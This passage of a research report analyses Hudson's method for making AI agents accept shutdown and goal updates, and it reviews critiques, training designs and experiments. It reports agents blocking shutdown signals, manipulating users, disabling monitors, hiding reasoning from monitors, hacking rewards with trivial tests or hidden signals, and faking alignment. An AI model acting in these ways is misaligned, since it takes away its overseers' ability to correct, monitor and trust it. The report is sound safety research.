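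Hudson advises attaching a penalty to disrupting the channels. This works only if the penalty matters under the original goal, which the developers may have got wrong. A fine, for example, wouldn't deter an agent that has no use for money. Hudson also suggests using several channels and a switch that shuts the agent down if any of them stops working, so that even accidental damage to one channel would stop the agent.

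The proofs don't cover shutdown through channels that nobody has designated. The agent resists a technician who unplugs it because the shutdown button has failed, just as it resists a thief. It might even seek power over people who could stop it through such channels. Hudson answers that the agent has less reason to seek power if it expects people to try the designated channels first, and that people can use those channels to stop any attempt to seize power.

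The first part of this answer has a problem. The agent forecasts what would happen if it refused, and people might respond to a refusal by cutting its power. If they would succeed half the time, going straight ahead and refusing is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 55. This is less than the 90 for the detour, so the agent blocks the signal. To prevent this, the forecast would have to assume that the refusal works and that nobody then stops the agent by other means.

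The transformation also leaves the agent free to influence people for reasons unrelated to updates. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise how long a person talks to it. A transformed version would have no direct reason to talk users out of shutting it down. But it would still earn reward by making them want to keep talking, which would make them less likely to shut it down.

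In the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson treated manipulation as another safe exploration problem, which the original goal can cover. A reader asked how a goal that ranks physical outcomes in 100 years could be used to tell whether someone had been manipulated in 2032. Hudson conceded the right tools do not exist yet and proposed low-impact, reversible behaviour to allow more time.

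Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can define manipulation well enough for this. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people's goals are unsettled and that good advice changes them too, so no known principle separates advice from manipulation. Penalising every change in what people want would discourage an AI from telling them facts. An AI that did not care what people came to believe would be bad at explaining anything difficult. Some readers replied that many cases are clear and that human judgement could settle many others. Such a rough standard might be enough if developers can correct the agent later, unless its influence has already made them less inclined to do so.

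Permanent harm may also come before anyone sends an update. Hudson suggests automatic triggers, such as having the agent shut down when it predicts a certain number of deaths within the hour, and points to research on cautious agents. In other cases, there may be no good update to send. If society comes to depend on AI systems, shutting them down could do more damage than leaving them on, and if people can't understand the systems' work, they may not know what goal to give them instead.

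Hudson acknowledges that whoever controls a designated channel can misuse it. A transformed agent accepts a harmful update as readily as a good one, since it gets the same bonus for both. Carey and Everitt note a similar problem with human control in general and say designers may have to limit what users can request.

### When shutdown itself does damage

The following example is original to this report. An agent can reach its target by a walkway, which is worth 100, or across the floor, which is worth 95. If it shuts down on the walkway, it falls and does 50 of damage. A shutdown on the floor does no harm. On either route, the agent has a 90% chance of receiving a shutdown signal before it arrives.

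| Route | Score for accepting under the transformed goal | Average result if the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 100 + 1 = 101 | 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100 = −35 |
| Floor | 95 + 1 = 96 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 |

The transformed agent takes the walkway. It predicts it will probably fall, but its score is calculated as if it refuses to shut down and so never falls. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares performance only up to the first signal.

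Carey and Everitt have a requirement that rules out this choice. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if a person requests shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that people request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect it to be better than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave people worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

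They added caution because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping it would be a disaster, even a vigilant person has no reason to stop it. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to people is at least zero. The agent on the walkway is obedient but not cautious, because shutting it down there is worth −50.

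Hudson leaves caution and vigilance to the original goal, but the walkway example shows that it matters how developers write them in. Adding a penalty of 50 for the damage changes nothing, because the damage happens only after a shutdown and the forecast is conditional on no shutdown. The goal would have to penalize the agent for using the walkway at all, and any penalty above 5 is enough to make it take the floor.

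A fixed charge sometimes makes the agent too careful, because the walkway is the better route if the chance of shutdown is below about 9%. Developers might therefore want to scale the charge to the risk, making it 0.9 × 50 = 45 here. But the agent could then reduce the charge by making a signal less likely. If blocking the signal took 2 off the walkway's value, the walkway would be worth 98 and the floor 95, so the agent would block the signal and take the walkway. To avoid this, the charge must not depend on anything the agent can do to the signal.

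To encourage vigilance, the original goal would also have to directly reward keeping people informed, because a reward for being shut down at the right time would have no effect on a forecast in which the agent is never shut down.

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt analyse, deals with the walkway more naturally. The agent adds its scores in two worlds, one where people request shutdown and one where they don't, and ignores its influence on which happens. If its goal for the shutdown world counts the damage, the walkway is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and the floor 95 + 0 = 95. The agent prepares for shutdown without trying to prevent it. However, this method does not ensure that people are well informed, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which such an agent manipulates the person who could stop it.

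They also identify a more basic difficulty with writing caution and vigilance into a goal. Both conditions refer to what is actually good for people. If developers could specify that exactly, they could build an agent to pursue it and would need instructions much less. Hudson's method is meant to work even when the developers have chosen the wrong goal, but developers who are wrong about the task may also be wrong about what counts as damage.

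Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that require less knowledge of human values. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. AI advisers that debate a plan's merits could help people judge when to stop it. In the walkway example, a general penalty for irreversible effects would help only if it applied to the risk of a fall, because the forecast never includes the fall itself.

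## Training an agent on the new goal and testing it

The transformed goal uses action-values as rewards, but nobody can calculate these exactly outside toy problems, so the agent has to learn to estimate them. Hudson adapts a standard design called actor-critic, in which one part of a neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another part, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. The two parts can share every layer except the last. Since the critic then works from the same information as the actor, Hudson treats its predictions as the agent's own beliefs.

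The critic predicts how much reward the agent would earn under the original goal if it refused updates. The actor learns from that prediction, plus the bonus δ whenever the agent accepts an update.

### Learning what a refusal would bring

A critic normally learns by comparing its predictions with what happened. This fails in the running example. If the agent accepts updates, the critic would learn to value the direct path at only 10, and the actor would go back to the detour.

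Hudson gets around this in two ways. If no signal arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, so the trip provides evidence about both. If a signal arrives and the agent accepts it, the trip ends early, and Hudson replaces the missing reward with the critic's own estimate of what refusing would have brought. The value of the direct path can then reach 100 even though most trips end in shutdown.

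The agent also has to actually refuse some updates. Otherwise the critic estimates the value of refusing only from trips without a signal, which may not be typical. If operators send a signal whenever a trip is going badly, every trip without a signal is a good one, and the critic overrates the path. The coin example of Soares and colleagues has this flaw, since the button stayed unpressed only after heads. Hudson's further reason is that refusals teach the agent that it can refuse.

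An agent that pursues the bonus will never refuse, so developers have to give it a reason to refuse. *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (2025) applies the same construction to monitoring by giving an agent a free option to override its monitor. In that paper, Hudson suggests that an override should still earn the bonus with some set probability. Hudson expects that refusals can become rarer as training continues and conjectures that their rate could fall to zero. While refusals still occur, developers can repeat an important update. An agent that refuses 5% of signals, independently each time, refuses two in a row only 0.25% of the time.

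### Training the actor

Adrià, a commenter on Hudson's forum post, asked how the method would work for modern language models, which give each action a probability rather than simply picking the one with the highest score. Training shifts those probabilities. Hudson proposed sampling several actions, averaging their scores with each score weighted by the action's probability, and making the actions that score above the average more likely.

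If the agent in the running example starts out equally likely to make each of its four choices, with δ = 1, its average score is 95.5. Going straight and accepting scores 5.5 above the average, and going straight and refusing scores 4.5 above it, so training at first encourages both. Going straight and refusing becomes less likely only once the average passes 100, which happens when the agent has almost stopped taking the detour. Hudson suggests always scoring the accepting and refusing versions of an action together, so that every training step favours accepting over refusing. A larger bonus should also help the agent learn to accept more quickly.

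Training steps change the agent's goal, so they also count as updates. If an agent kept learning while it worked, and the changes arrived outside the designated channels, it could have a reason to avoid them. Hudson's algorithm therefore stores the agent's experience and changes the network only after the agent chooses an action that accepts updates. If the agent refuses, the experience stays stored until the agent next accepts.

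Adrià also objected that the agent needs a lot of practice before its estimates are any good, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would already know much of what it needs to know about the world, and that training outside a simulation is difficult for advanced AI in general. His reply seems right about the need for practice, but the transformation itself requires real refusals, so developers must work for a while with an agent that sometimes ignores a shutdown request.

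### Why one critic may not be enough

The critic's predictions decide what the agent does, but training can check only the prediction for the action the agent takes. A capable critic might exploit this. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson explains the problem with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Someone who wants a good outcome must choose between action A, which produces it 50% of the time, and action B, which produces it 25% of the time. A forecaster predicts the results of both actions but is scored only on the chosen one, receiving the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

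If the forecaster is honest, the person chooses A, and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If it instead puts A's chance of success at 20%, the person chooses B. The result of B is easier to predict, so the forecaster's average score rises to −0.56. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because A is never tried.

A critic could likewise underrate actions with uncertain results and steer the agent towards predictable ones. The actor and critic might even cooperate, with the critic overrating predictable actions and the actor taking them. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a critic for its influence on the actor, so something else would have to produce this behaviour. Hudson suggests, for example, that it could arise if the critic has learned to search for predictions that will score well, or if developers train many models and keep the ones with the best scores.

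The remedy uses two critics, or two copies of one, and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the other. In the example, suppose one forecaster dishonestly forecasts 20% for A, the other honestly forecasts 50%, and the person relies on the more optimistic forecast for each action. The person then chooses A. The dishonest forecaster averages −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so the dishonest one loses by about 0.22. Neither forecaster would gain by steering the person to B, because two honest forecasts for B always tie.

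Hudson proves that with this scoring, whenever no forecaster could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the person takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but a critic in training doesn't know them. In a toy environment, competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The grid-world agents described below had one critic each, so those experiments don't test this remedy.

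### Letting a person make the forecast

A person, rather than a critic, could supply the forecast. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at Google DeepMind. The agent is also myopic, and part of its immediate reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

Myopic training is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding easy. With myopic training on the same rewards, the model earned less reward but wrote better code,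 as measured by separate tests.

The drawback is that the agent learns only long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Their method would probably never have taught that move. Hudson prefers the critic for this reason, expecting human forecasts to reduce the agent's abilities noticeably.

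But a critic learns from real results, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring reward hacking back. In another of their tasks, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. When they replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result a fixed copy of the model got from it, the summarising model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though training was still myopic.

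A transformed agent has no protection against this. If the original goal rewards trivial tests, the critic will learn to score them highly, and the agent will write them. Developers can then correct the agent without it resisting, but only if they notice the problem. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works even when developers don't notice.

### Shutdown and fruit picking in small grid worlds

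Hudson trained small neural networks on two tasks in grid worlds, simple environments made of square tiles. In the shutdown test, the agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a target, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. On the way it must cross two tiles, each of which shuts it down 90% of the time unless the agent first presses a button to disable that tile. Only one tile is a designated channel, whose signal the agent can refuse without penalty. The agent should disable the other tile, leave the designated one working, and accept shutdown if the signal comes.

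Each agent first learned from 512 demonstrations of good routes, all of which included refusing shutdown, and then practised for 1,024 episodes. Hudson ran this training 64 times for each of five kinds of agent. One kind had the transformed goal, with a bonus of 8. The other four had standard training: one with no changes, one with a reward of 2 for shutting down when asked, one with a reward of 128 for doing so, and one without the option to refuse.

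Hudson ran the goal-change test 32 times and varied how much fruit the grid contained. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it triggers an update 90% of the time. An agent that accepts the update picks only ripe fruit from then on.

| Agent | Shutdown accepted, both tiles active | Shutdown accepted, only the designated tile active | Goal change accepted with plentiful, medium and scarce fruit |
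|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 92% | 98%, 98%, 95% |
| Standard training | 6% | 8% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Small reward for updates | 6% | 8% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Large reward for updates | 9% | 9% | 96%, 88%, 74% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 2% | 30%, 48%, 65% |

Signals arrived 90% of the time, so acceptance rates of 89% and 92% are about as high as possible. When the designated tile was switched off from the start, the transformed agents also reached the target every time, so they had not become worse at the task. They learned to accept even though every demonstration had shown them refusing.

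Agents that could not refuse behaved much as expected from the running example. In the shutdown test, 63% disabled the designated tile when both tiles were active, and 80% did so when it was the only active one. In the fruit test, they avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.3 pieces when fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.8 under standard training. They also picked about a third less of the other fruit, so they lost a good deal of reward by avoiding updates.

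The comparison with agents given a large reward for updates is less informative, because those agents never learned to maximise their reward. In the shutdown test, accepting would bring such an agent 128 nine times out of ten, while refusing would bring at most 32. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore accept, and if no signal came, it would keep stepping back onto the tile until one did. The trained agents, which had started from demonstrations of refusing, mostly refused and walked on to the target.

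Much the same happened with the fruit. The best strategy for these agents was to head straight for supervised fruit and get updated. They often passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit, but when fruit was scarce they accepted an update only 74% of the time. Their failures show that this reward was hard to learn from in the time available, but are weak evidence of what a better-trained agent would do with it. The case against a large reward still rests on the argument that it gives an agent a reason to provoke updates.

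### A test with language models

Hudson also described the transformed goal in a prompt to the three language models in the coding experiment, which had disabled the monitor in 73% of runs. Each model attempted 64 tasks in each condition.

With the transformed goal, the models disabled it in only 1% of cases. They kept cheating about as often as before, which fits the theory because the transformation leaves the original goal in place.

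However, the prompt for the transformed goal included an instruction not to disable the monitor, so the fall may show only that the models follow instructions.

The rate at which models tried to hide their reasoning from the monitor fell from about 17% to 0.1%. This result is more interesting because hiding reasoning is a different way of escaping correction. But nearly all the attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, which tried it in 47% of the runs where it cheated and could disable the monitor. The other two models did so in less than 2% of such runs. Kimi-K2.5 also hid its reasoning about as often when it could disable the monitor as when it couldn't. If it had been responding to incentives as the theory assumes, being able to disable the monitor without penalty should have made hiding pointless.

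Hudson did not train any of these models on the transformed goal. The experiment shows that models can act on a description of the goal, but not whether training would give them that goal.

### Would a trained model reason this way?

Hudson assumes that agents follow causal decision theory, meaning they choose actions based on what those actions will cause. Adrià doubted this because language models can already reason using other decision theories, and because reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy that the agent applies repeatedly. Adrià thought this kind of training was closer to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its choice determined what every agent with the same decision procedure will do.

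The difference matters because the transformation depends on myopia. Suppose an agent can tamper with its own predictions, which lowers its reward by 1 now and raises it by 5 at the next step. A myopic agent that reasons causally won't tamper, because the gain comes too late to count. But an agent that sees its choices at different steps as linked may reason that if it tampers now, it will also have tampered one step ago. It then expects a net gain of 4 at the present step, so it tampers, and giving the reward early no longer prevents this.

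Hudson replied that training would probably select against such reasoning. If it did not, developers could train models to reason causally, or include the requirement in the principles they train models to follow. Hudson was not confident that this would be robust, and lists the reliance on causal reasoning as one of the work's main limitations. If agents do not reason causally by default, developers will have to instil that too.

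Adrià's broadest objection was that trained models may not pursue reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but the model need not have reward as a goal or even represent it. Hudson agreed that this is probably true of current models, but thought it was less of a problem than it seems. A model with no goals has less reason to resist correction, and the transformed reward would still reinforce accepting updates. Hudson worried about later models, which may become more goal-directed as developers improve them.

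Newer evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can push models in that direction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

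The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn reward. The experiment does not show whether the model wants reward for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues stress that the tendency can vary with the kind of task.

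This supports Hudson's expectation that models will become more responsive to incentives, but it also raises a problem for the transformation. A model that seeks reward would accept updates during training because it believes that accepting them brings the bonus. After release, when there is no bonus, it might stop. A deceptively aligned model could also accept updates during training and refuse them later. Either model would look the same in training as one that had learned the transformed goal. Researchers could use the same method to look for the difference, training one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards accepting updates and another to believe that it rewards refusing them. If the second copy started to refuse, its earlier acceptance had depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.
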